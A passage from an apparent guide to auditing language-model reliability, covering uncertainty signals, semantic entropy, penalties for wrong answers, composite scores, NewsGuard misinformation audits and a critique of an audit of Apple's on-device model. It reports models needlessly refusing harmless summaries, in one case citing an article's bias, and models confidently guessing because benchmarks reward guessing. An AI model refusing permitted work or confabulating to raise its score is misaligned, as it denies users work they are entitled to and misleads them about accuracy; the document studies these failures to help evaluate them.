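More detailed displays of uncertainty can have unexpected effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of made people agree with it more often. Showing a score for each step of the argument made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved their accuracy. An auditor should therefore test the exact display users will see, since a good measure of uncertainty may not be enough to help them judge answers.

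### Signals from a single answer

A developer can also use an error signal without showing it to anyone, for example to hold back a doubtful answer. The cheapest signals come from text the model has already written. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, look for hedges such as "maybe" in the model's written reasoning and for signs that it went back to check, such as "let me verify". Their ratio is

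*h* / (*v* + 1),

where *h* is the number of hedges and *v* the number of checks. Four hedges and one check give a ratio of 2, and two more checks reduce it to 1. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model did something about it.

Across seven reasoning models, answers whose reasoning contained no hedges were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Answers without hedged reasoning made up 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's total but less than 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. All the questions were multiple choice. Checking for hedges works only if the developer can see the reasoning or a summary of it.

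Long reasoning is another sign of a wrong answer, probably because hard questions take more work. On four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median reasoning length was 1.3 to 4.8 times greater for wrong answers than for right ones. The lengths overlapped heavily, though, so many right answers also came with long reasoning.

These signals don't transfer reliably between systems. The Apple audit found none that worked well on both factual questions and mathematics. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that high token probabilities indicated right answers when a Qwen3 model's reasoning mode was off, but wrong answers when it was on.

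### Agreement among several answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. SelfCheckGPT uses this by generating several more answers to the same question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as looking for sentences in the original answer that the others contradict. If a biography gives a scientist's birthplace as Leeds and the other versions give Bristol, Cork and Leeds, the birthplace is suspect, even if the rest of the biography is accurate.

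Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question. The developer collects perhaps ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a small language model does the grouping, placing two answers together if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

If seven of ten answers date a bridge to 1777, two to 1790 and one to 1805, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

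The results don't always justify generating ten answers. The table shows averages for the seven models and three sets of questions in *SELFDOUBT*.

| Signal | Answers needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reasoning | 1 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hedges and checks | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length with stated confidence | 1 | 0.78 |
| Hedges and checks with stated confidence | 1 | 0.79 |

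Semantic entropy did worse still on GPT-5.4. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested it on seven sets of questions and tasks, including financial summaries and handwritten cheques. Its AUROC was about 0.5 on four of them and about 0.62 on the other three, mainly because models often gave the same wrong answer every time. Depending on the task, all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of the cases where the model hallucinated.

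### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times, whether that answer is right or wrong, and asking another hundred times uses more compute without helping to tell which it is.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect by collecting 15 extra answers to each question and separating errors that the model repeated every time from errors that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Most of the scores on repeated errors were below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Scores this low can occur because the model's answers agree perfectly when it repeats an error but vary a little on some questions it gets right, so the error looks more trustworthy than those right answers.

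The problem is likely to grow as models improve. In the same study, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 200 varying and 50 repeated errors per 1,000 questions, and a larger one makes 60 and 50. The larger model makes fewer errors overall, but repeated questioning can't catch 45% of them, compared with 20% for the small model.

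Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else the same. On five benchmarks, reasoning always raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also reduced the number of wrong answers, so a developer wouldn't want to switch it off to make wrong answers match less often.

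High agreement among a model's own answers is poor evidence that it is more accurate than another model. In a small test of 48 graduate science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of three Claude models, with average agreement of 94%, but its most common answer was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Sonnet 4.6.

### A second model

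A second model can catch some repeated errors because it may not make the same mistakes as the first. The developer can ask it the same question and compare answers, or ask it to judge the first model's answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead measures how unlikely the first model's answer is under the second model's token probabilities. This usually requires one extra call.

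How much a second model helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of results and 60% on another. These rates are higher, but they leave out the questions that the second model got right. If the second model also fails on 20% of the questions the first one got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on half of those, it repeats only 10% of the first model's errors.

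Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors, so the second model should differ in both. More accurate models also shared more errors, so two leading models may be less independent than they seem.

Adding many more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

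To save money, some systems call a second model only when the first seems unsure, so they miss errors that the first model makes consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers on which the first model was most consistent, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Sending the second model at least some of the answers that look safe is therefore worthwhile.

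A second model detects wrong answers best when it has a document to check them against. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether medical research abstracts supported a smaller model's answers. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.95 and took about 5 seconds per answer, compared with 0.87 and about 28 seconds for SelfCheckGPT. The researchers created the unsupported answers by swapping in contradictory documents, and the subtler errors of ordinary use may be harder to catch.

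### A search for sources

Searching for evidence is the most direct way to catch an error that a model repeats. A checking system splits the answer into separate claims, searches for each one, and has a model compare the claim with the results. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that methods using outside knowledge were better than methods based on the model's own uncertainty at reducing errors that recur however the prompt is worded. A search can still confirm a popular myth if enough websites repeat it.

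Using search to check a single claim costs little, but checking a whole answer this way can cost far more than generating it. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports a cost of about $1 to $3 per 100 claims. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), an article that cost about 0.1 cents to generate with a cheap model cost more than 20 cents to check, mostly for searches. A homework service could reasonably check the names and dates in an essay plan and skip the advice on structure.

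Search doesn't guarantee good evidence either. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models and concluded that reasoning and web search were not enough and that the models needed evidence selected for the task.

Users also do not always benefit from the sources a search finds. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 14 of 1,000 people said they always checked a chatbot's answers. The homework service could print the supporting sentence from the source beside each claim, so that a pupil can see a mismatch without opening the link.

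## Combining the measures into a profile or a score

The auditor of the homework service now has figures for calibration, invented answers, refusals and detectability, and the service's manager wants to know which of two models to use. A capability score is a crude way to choose, because it gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. In September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Edwin Zhang and Santosh Vempala, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argued that this kind of scoring is one reason models confabulate.

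### Why models guess

When only right answers count, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. The paper looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

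OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has the higher accuracy. Per 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, with 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

Scoring explains why confabulation survives the later stages of training. The paper traces its origin to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. The proof turns the model into a sorting machine. Take a mixture of statements, half from the training text and half random falsehoods, and accept every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would sort this mixture well, so a model that sorts badly must also write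 falsehoods. Apart from some small corrections,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes.

Models easily tell misspelled words from correct ones and seldom misspell, because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a birthday they never saw, because birthdays follow none. To estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, the paper uses Alan Turing's method of estimating the chance that the next observation will be new from the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

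Some errors have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. A better model can avoid such mistakes, but it can't recover a birthday that was never in its training data. It can still decline to give one, so the paper concludes that errors are inevitable only for models straight from pretraining. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reported almost the reverse, that OpenAI had admitted models will always hallucinate.

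### Objections to the account

The paper's proof covers pretraining. Its claim about benchmarks rests on an argument about incentives, and it reports no experiment in which changing the scoring made models guess less. Net scores on *AA-Omniscience*, which subtracts points for wrong answers, have risen sharply since 2025, but newer models also know more, so the rise doesn't show whether the scoring reduced guessing.

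The Decoder doubts that teaching models to express uncertainty would stop chatbots from repeating propaganda. The objection is serious because a model that treats a false website as reliable will assign high confidence to its claims. The paper lists copying from bad data as a separate cause of error, and it notes that models still have an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful.

InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination also affects the paper by Kalai and colleagues. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) think testers and regulators have settled for too narrow a view, because fluent text can mislead people and still pass an accuracy check. They were criticising evaluation in general, but the point also applies to the method Kalai and colleagues use, which sorts responses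 into right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues concede that this ignores how serious an error is, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The paper proposes that benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t* and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

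*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. (The paper prints 2 points for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

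Which model scores higher can depend on the penalty. For example, the two models from the section on invented answers are each asked 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right, gets 300 wrong and declines 100. Model B gets 400 right, gets 100 wrong and declines 500.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 600 | 400 |
| 1 point | 50% | 300 | 300 |
| 3 points | 75% | −300 | 100 |
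| 9 points | 90% | −2,100 | −500 |

Model A scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one point, and model B does when it is more. A system that declined every question would score zero, so a negative score means that users would be better off without the model. The score turns negative once the threshold exceeds selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that the model gets right, which is 67% for model A and 80% for model B. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.04 points.

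Kalai and colleagues admit that the ideal penalty would match the harm that errors cause, and consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm varies with the task and the user. An auditor of one service has an easier job. If checking an answer independently costs *L* and a mistake costs *M*, the threshold is

*t* = 1 − *L*/*M*.

The payroll clerk from the first section needs five minutes to look something up and an hour to fix a mistake, so the threshold is 92% and the penalty is 11 points. Model A scores −2,700 and model B −700. The clerk would spend 308 hours on the 1,000 questions with model A, 142 with model B, and 83 looking everything up without either.

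Stating the threshold also lets the auditor test whether a model can act on it. The auditor runs the same questions with different thresholds, for example 50%, 75% and 90%. If the model follows the instruction, it will answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and at least 90% of its answers will be right at the 90% threshold. This tests what a developer could achieve with a line in the system prompt. Pupils don't state thresholds, so the audit should score the service's ordinary answers separately.

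### The curve of error against coverage

Models A and B each answered a certain share of the questions, and a developer could lower that share by withholding doubtful answers. An error–coverage curve shows the effect of withholding more or fewer answers. It plots the share of answers that are wrong against coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. To draw the curve, the auditor sorts the answers by confidence, calculates the error rate for the most confident ones, and recalculates it while adding less confident answers.

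In the calibration section's worked example, a model gave 100 answers, 63 of them right, at three levels of confidence. The table compares that model with another from the same section, which was equally accurate but always more confident when right than when wrong.

| Answers shown | Coverage | Wrong answers: worked example | Wrong answers: confidence always higher when right |
|---|---|---|---|
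| The 50 most confident | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| The 80 most confident | 80% | 34% | 21% |
| All 100 | 100% | 37% | 37% |

The first model's curve is nearly flat, so withholding half its answers hardly lowers its error rate. The second model could answer 63 questions without a mistake. If the manager wants an error rate below 10%, only the second model can provide it, although the two have the same accuracy and, when they answer every question, the same score under any penalty.

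Model A has 90% coverage and a 33% error rate, and model B has 50% coverage and a 20% error rate. Each pair of figures is only one point on that model's curve, so we can't tell from them which model's confidence values better separate right answers from wrong ones. Withholding model A's 400 least confident answers would lower its coverage to 50%, the same as model B's. If model A's confidence values were unrelated to correctness, about 33% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. If the values were good, perhaps 10% would be wrong, compared with 20% for model B.

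The left end of a curve is the least certain part because it is based on the fewest answers. The 30% error rate at half coverage comes from 15 mistakes in 50 answers, so its 95% range is 19% to 44%. An auditor should draw the 95% range around the curve and mark the point where the product now operates.

### Averaging twelve measures

A curve covers only right, wrong and withheld answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* combines a wider set of measures into one score. It tests 15 models as agents on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempts every task five times and is also tested with reworded instructions, tools that fail a fifth of the time, and data in unfamiliar formats.

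| Group | Measures | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; same cost | One third |
| Robustness | Success kept when tools fail, when formats change and when the wording changes | One third |
| Predictability | Calibration; AUROC; Brier score | One third, all of it from the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how serious the breach is | None |

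Eight of the twelve measures enter the overall score, with unequal weights. The Brier score counts for one third of the total, and the two measures of the agent's actions count for one eighteenth each.

Some of the measures can give a less successful agent a higher score. Consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1, the maximum. Robustness is relative to the agent's normal success rate. An agent that drops from 20% to 19% when its tools fail scores 0.95, while one that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, although it is still far more useful. The paper deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, so a buyer needs the success rate beside the score.

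The researchers left safety out of the average because rare disasters barely lower an average. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three groups and causes the most serious kind of harm on 1 task in 100. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and including it would raise the average from 0.80 to 0.85. They instead treat safety as a hard limit that high scores in the other groups cannot offset.

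Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The overall score also hides differences between the measures. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA their confidence became no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest it became worse. The trend may be flat partly because most models already score near the maximum for handling failed tools and changed formats, which together make up two ninths of the overall score. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.

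### How far the weights decide the ranking

Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a simpler average, the Composite Reliability Score, and apply it to ten open models on five sets of questions. It has three parts, each from 0 to 1:

- calibration, which is 1 − ECE/(the largest ECE in the test);
- robustness, the share of accuracy that remains after typing errors, paraphrases and hostile rewording;
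- uncertainty, which is (AUROC − 0.5)/0.5.

With equal weights, Mistral-8x22B ranks first with a score of 0.81. Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and reported that the top three and bottom three models kept their places. Readers can test more sets of weights using the published component scores.

| Model | Equal weights | Half on calibration | Half on uncertainty | Uncertainty only |
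|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8x22B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Qwen3-235B | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3rd | 2nd | 3rd | Joint 6th |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4th | 4th | 5th | 5th |
| Gemma 2 | 6th | 6th | 4th | 2nd |

Mistral-8x22B has the best result on all three parts, so it ranks first under any choice of weights. The other models' ranks depend on the weights to varying degrees. DeepSeek's lead over Qwen in the second column is only 0.003, which rounding could explain. Gemma 2 overtakes Llama 4 Scout once uncertainty has more than 46% of the weight, if the other two parts share the rest equally. An auditor who publishes a composite can report such thresholds so readers can judge whether their own priorities would change the order.

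A measure's scale can matter as much as its weight. The calibration part of the score compares each model with the worst one tested, so Falcon-7B, which was the worst, scores zero even though its ECE of 0.062 is small by most standards. If the researchers had added a model with an ECE of 0.20, Falcon-7B would have scored 0.69 with the same answers.

Some of the published totals also don't match the average of their parts. The average is 0.58 for Mistral-7B, but the paper gives 0.63. For LLaMA-3-7B the average is 0.38 and the published total is 0.57, and for Falcon-7B they are 0.31 and 0.52. The Mistral-7B error matters most, because the paper treats scores below 0.6 as unsuitable for safety-critical use, and the correct average is below that threshold. DeepSeek's uncertainty score is also wrong if the paper's AUROC of 0.878 is right, since the formula then gives 0.76 instead of the published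 0.63. Recalculating every model's uncertainty score this way would move DeepSeek above Qwen into second place.

A score of 0.8 or more, the top tier, supposedly makes a model suitable for use with minimal supervision. Mistral-8x22B exceeds that threshold by 0.01, a gap that Salla and colleagues elsewhere call statistically meaningless. The score also omits over-refusal and, as they acknowledge, hallucination, so a model could reach the top tier and still invent facts or refuse harmless requests.

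### Fewer refusals and more false claims

Audits by NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, give a clear example of a result that depends on how two measures are combined. The audits test every chatbot on ten false claims that are spreading in the news. NewsGuard presents each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as an attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

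NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The last three rows of the table apply the penalty rule to its figures, counting a debunked claim as a right answer.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Score with no penalty | 51 | 65 |
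| Score with a 1-point penalty | 33 | 30 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −3 | −40 |

NewsGuard's headline was that false information had nearly doubled in a year, but its broader failure rate, which counts both non-answers and repeated false claims, fell from 49% to 35%. Both figures are correct because the chatbots replaced 31 percentage points of non-answers with 14 more points of debunking and 17 more of false claims. If a debunking scores one point and a non-answer scores zero, 2025 is worse than the year before when the penalty for a repeated falsehood is more than about 0.8 points. A penalty below that is hard to defend for news, where a false answer can spread.

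NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to propaganda sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the same changes made chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. The audit can't measure that benefit, because all its questions concern false claims. Its broader failure rate also counts non-answers to the third kind of prompt, which tries to get the chatbot to produce propaganda, even though refusing may be the right response.

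The size of the increase is less certain than the headline suggests. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of repeated false claims at 20% in July 2025, barely above the August 2024 figure and a month before the 35% result. Each audit uses new claims, and some are harder to debunk than others. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because fact-checkers will have published more about the claims by then.

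Results for individual chatbots are less certain still. In August 2025, Claude repeated the claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each rate comes from 30 answers (three prompts for each of ten claims), so Claude's 95% range is about 3% to 26% and Gemini's 7% to 34%. The audit distinguishes Claude from Pi but not from Gemini. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the three prompts about each claim are not independent.

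The rate has since fallen from its August 2025 level. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a joint test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, the same share as in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, which used different questions.

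The NPR test also compared chatbots with search engines. It counted a failure only when a response didn't challenge the false narrative at all, or when the relevant links on the first page of results offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Lower coverage didn't guarantee fewer errors. Microsoft Bing showed a summary for under half the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the narrative. Google showed one for all but three questions, and most of its summaries debunked the narrative. Google objected that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

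### A one-page report

An audit should mainly report a profile of separate measures, because readers will weigh errors, refusals and coverage differently. Each measure needs a range and a minimum standard set before the test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends such minimum standards before an organisation moves an agent from a trial into regular use, and stricter ones where no person checks the agent's work.

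One page is enough for the homework service. It starts with the system, the users and the test dates, and refers to the full configuration record. The main table follows, and the results shown here are invented.

| Measure | Result | 95% range | Minimum standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions answered | 372 of 400 (93%) | 90–95% | At least 90% | Met |
| Everyday questions answered wrongly | 12 of 400 (3%) | 1.7–5.2% | At most 5% | Unresolved |
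| False premises corrected | 80 of 100 | 71–87% | At least 90% | Not met |
| Sound questions wrongly challenged | 4 of 100 | 1.6–9.8% | At most 10% | Met |
| Average confidence above accuracy | 8 points (300 answers) | 4–12 points | At most 15 points | Met |
| Harmless sensitive requests refused | 6 of 150 (4%) | 1.8–8.5% | At most 10% | Met |
| Harmful requests refused | 60 of 60 | 94–100% | At least 95% | Unresolved |
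| Wrong answers that pupils would use | 62 of 100 | 52–71% | At most 50% | Not met |

The system meets a standard if the whole range is on the right side of it, and misses it if the whole range is on the wrong side. If the range spans the standard, the result is unresolved and the auditor needs a larger sample. A new sample of 500 everyday questions with the same 3% error rate would have an upper limit of 4.9% and meet the standard. For harmful requests, the auditor would need at least 73 refusals with no failures.

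If the auditor turned each result into a percentage where higher is better and averaged the percentages, this system would score 86.5%. The manager could not tell from that score that pupils would use most of the wrong answers they see.

As with comparisons between models, the more standards an audit sets, the more likely a good system is to miss one by chance. It is therefore better to set standards only for the few measures that would change the decision and report the rest without a pass or fail judgment.

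Below the table, the auditor can add the error–coverage curve, the grader's measured error rates, any results that changed between runs, and the system changes that would require a new test. If the manager still wants a single score, the auditor can put it at the bottom of the page with its weights and the thresholds at which another model would rank first.

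## One audit examined in full: the language model on Apple devices

In 2026, Pandey and colleagues audited the small language model built into iPhones, iPads and Macs for calibration, invented answers, over-refusal and detectability of errors. App developers can use the model for free, and it runs on the device, so an app can show users its answers with no larger model to fall back on. Some of the audit's results hold up well, but others look different when compared with Apple's documentation or the audit's own numbers.

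### Which version Apple measures

Apple specialises its general model for particular features by adding adapters, small sets of extra weights trained for one task. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) gives benchmark scores for the general model, which has about 3 billion parameters, but none for a summarising adapter. The report therefore doesn't support Pandey and colleagues' claim that outsiders can't check the published results because Apple benchmarks a private, adapted version and gives developers only the general one. In a shorter overview of the same models, Apple (2025) explains that it evaluates adapters separately.

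Compression causes a smaller gap. Apple compares its model with rivals using weights stored at 16 bits each, but devices run a version compressed to 2 bits per weight. Compression lowers the model's score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, from 67.8% to 64.4%. That would put it below Qwen-2.5-3B (66.4%), though Qwen's score would probably fall too if a developer compressed it for a phone. Neither document gives rates for calibration, invented answers or needless refusals, so the audit adds information whichever version Apple benchmarks.

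### Questions, comparison models and grading

| Items | What they measure | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 factual questions from TriviaQA and the multilingual Global-MMLU | Calibration and confident errors | Exact match with the key, after standardising the text |
| 110 false-premise questions and 150 answerable controls | Invented answers and needless abstention | Fixed patterns for refusals and objections |
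| 310 emails, news items and technical texts to summarise | Over-refusal and fidelity to the text | GPT-4o-mini judged fidelity; a second model agreed 88% of the time |
| Separate trivia and school mathematics problems | Signals that an answer is wrong | Match with the key |

The comparison models were Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3B, all of similar size. An answer counts as confident if the model rates its own confidence at least 80 out of 100.

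That threshold leaves a gap in the grading of false-premise questions. If a model accepts the premise and answers at 70% confidence, its answer counts as neither an abstention nor a confident confabulation, so it doesn't appear in the headline rate. Apple's model almost always gives near-certain confidence, so the gap doesn't lower its rate.

### The results together

| Measure | Apple | Gemma | Llama | Ministral |
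|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ECE, in percentage points | 70.1 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Factual answers both confident and wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| False premises answered confidently | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless summaries refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries supported by the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
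| AUROC of visible features | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

On the factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and hardly varied, so an ECE of 70 means that it got about 29% of them right. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the ECE is partly mechanical, and they put more weight on the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.47, with a 95% range of 0.456 to 0.485, which means the model was very slightly more confident when it was wrong. A developer therefore can't use its stated confidence to decide which answers to show. This is the audit's firmest result, because it rests on thousands of answers and doesn't depend on the other models.

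An accuracy of 29% is low enough to raise doubts about the grading. Before compression, Apple's model scored 60.6% on a multilingual version of MMLU. If it did as well on Global-MMLU, and half the audit's questions came from there, those questions alone would bring its overall accuracy to 30%. The score may be low because most of the questions were trivia, or because many were in languages the model doesn't support. But exact matching may also have rejected some correct answers. Reading 50 replies beside their grades would help show whether it did.

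Trivia may not be a fair test of this model. Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) warns against relying on the model for facts, and gives an example in which it describes a plain bagel as covered in toppings. But an app's users are unlikely to have seen that warning, and they could not infer it from the model's confidence.

On the false-premise questions, Apple's model abstained or objected 31% of the time and confidently answered the rest. It declined only 1 of the 150 controls, so it wasn't refusing at random. Its 69% failure rate (95% range 60% to 77%) is far above the other models' rates. Part of the difference may come from the confidence threshold, and part from guided generation, an Apple feature that makes the model fill in a fixed structure. The audit used this feature for most of its tests, and a structure with a field for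 the answer may leave the model little room to object to the question.

Summarising is closer to what Apple designed the model for, and its summaries were the best supported of the four models'. But the support score seems to leave out the 57 of 310 requests that the model refused, because the published 95% range of 81.8% to 90.3% is about as wide as the remaining 253 summaries would produce. If so, the model wrote about 218 well-supported summaries, or 70% of those requested. That puts it behind Gemma and Llama, which refused nothing. Gemma would better serve a user who needs every email summarised, while someone who can do without a few summaries may prefer Apple's model.

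The comparison models ran on a hosting company's servers, without Apple's filters and possibly at higher numerical precision. Pandey and colleagues retested those models with more randomness. The models' calibration error and rates of confident error changed by at most 3.5 points, and Apple's model still ranked last on all three measures. The randomness setting therefore doesn't explain the ranking, but the other differences in how the models ran remain.

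### The permissive mode

Apple's framework checks both the request and the reply with filters it calls guardrails. Developers can select a permissive mode meant for tasks such as summarising the news. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 304 of the summaries in this mode, only one result changed, so they concluded that a wrong setting had not caused the refusals.

Permissive mode may have had no effect in this audit. In the developer forum thread *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, an app developer cites Apple's documentation as stating that permissive mode applies only to plain text, and that guided generation keeps the default guardrails. With permissive mode on, the developer's snooker app could answer a question about the player Judd Trump in plain text, but the same question failed under guided generation. If the audit used guided generation for its summaries,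 as it did by default, both sides of its comparison ran under the default guardrails.

Plain-text output might not have solved the problem either. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app reports that permissive mode stopped the guardrail errors, but that the model's replies were then often refusals, one of which gave an article's bias as the reason. The model accepted some of the same articles under guided generation. An Apple engineer replied that a program can't always distinguish such a refusal from a summary. A better test would request plain-text replies to the 310 texts, with permissive mode on and off, and have people read them.

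Retrying refused requests might help. In a reply to *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer estimates that about 80% of refusals disappeared on a retry with slightly different randomness. At that rate, one retry would cut the audit's refusals from 18% to about 4%. This is one person's estimate, but it would be easy to check.

Pandey and colleagues treat the invented answers and the needless refusals as one fault, the model's unreliability in determining when to withhold an answer. They argue that no single threshold could fix both, since loosening it would produce more inventions and tightening it more refusals. But the two problems probably have different causes, because the needless refusals are policy refusals and the inventions are failures to abstain. Apple could therefore relax its safety policy without affecting how the model handles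 false premises.

### Whether the wrong answers look different

For the detectability test, Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see. A simple classifier using all 15 features had an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible one had 0.566. Both passed the equivalence test, which had a limit of 0.60.

The paper calls this indistinguishable from chance, despite the faint cue mentioned earlier. It also describes the errors of Apple's model as less detectable than any other model's, although it reports a figure of 0.542 for Gemma. It counts 108 invented answers to false premises among the wrong answers, but 69.1% of 110 is only 76. The extra 32 may come from additional runs. None of these slips changes the main finding that the features are almost useless.

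Grading errors are unlikely to change the result either. If exact matching marked some right answers as wrong, the two groups would look more alike than they really are. But between a third and a half of the answers marked wrong would have to be right to lower a true AUROC of 0.60 to the measured values.

A more important limitation is that the answers were short. Someone who sees only "1912" has no hedging or odd detail to notice, so the result may not apply to the longer text that many apps display. The audit also involved no human readers, and Pandey and colleagues claim only that the output lacks a usable cue, not that they measured how often people are misled.

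### One answer against five

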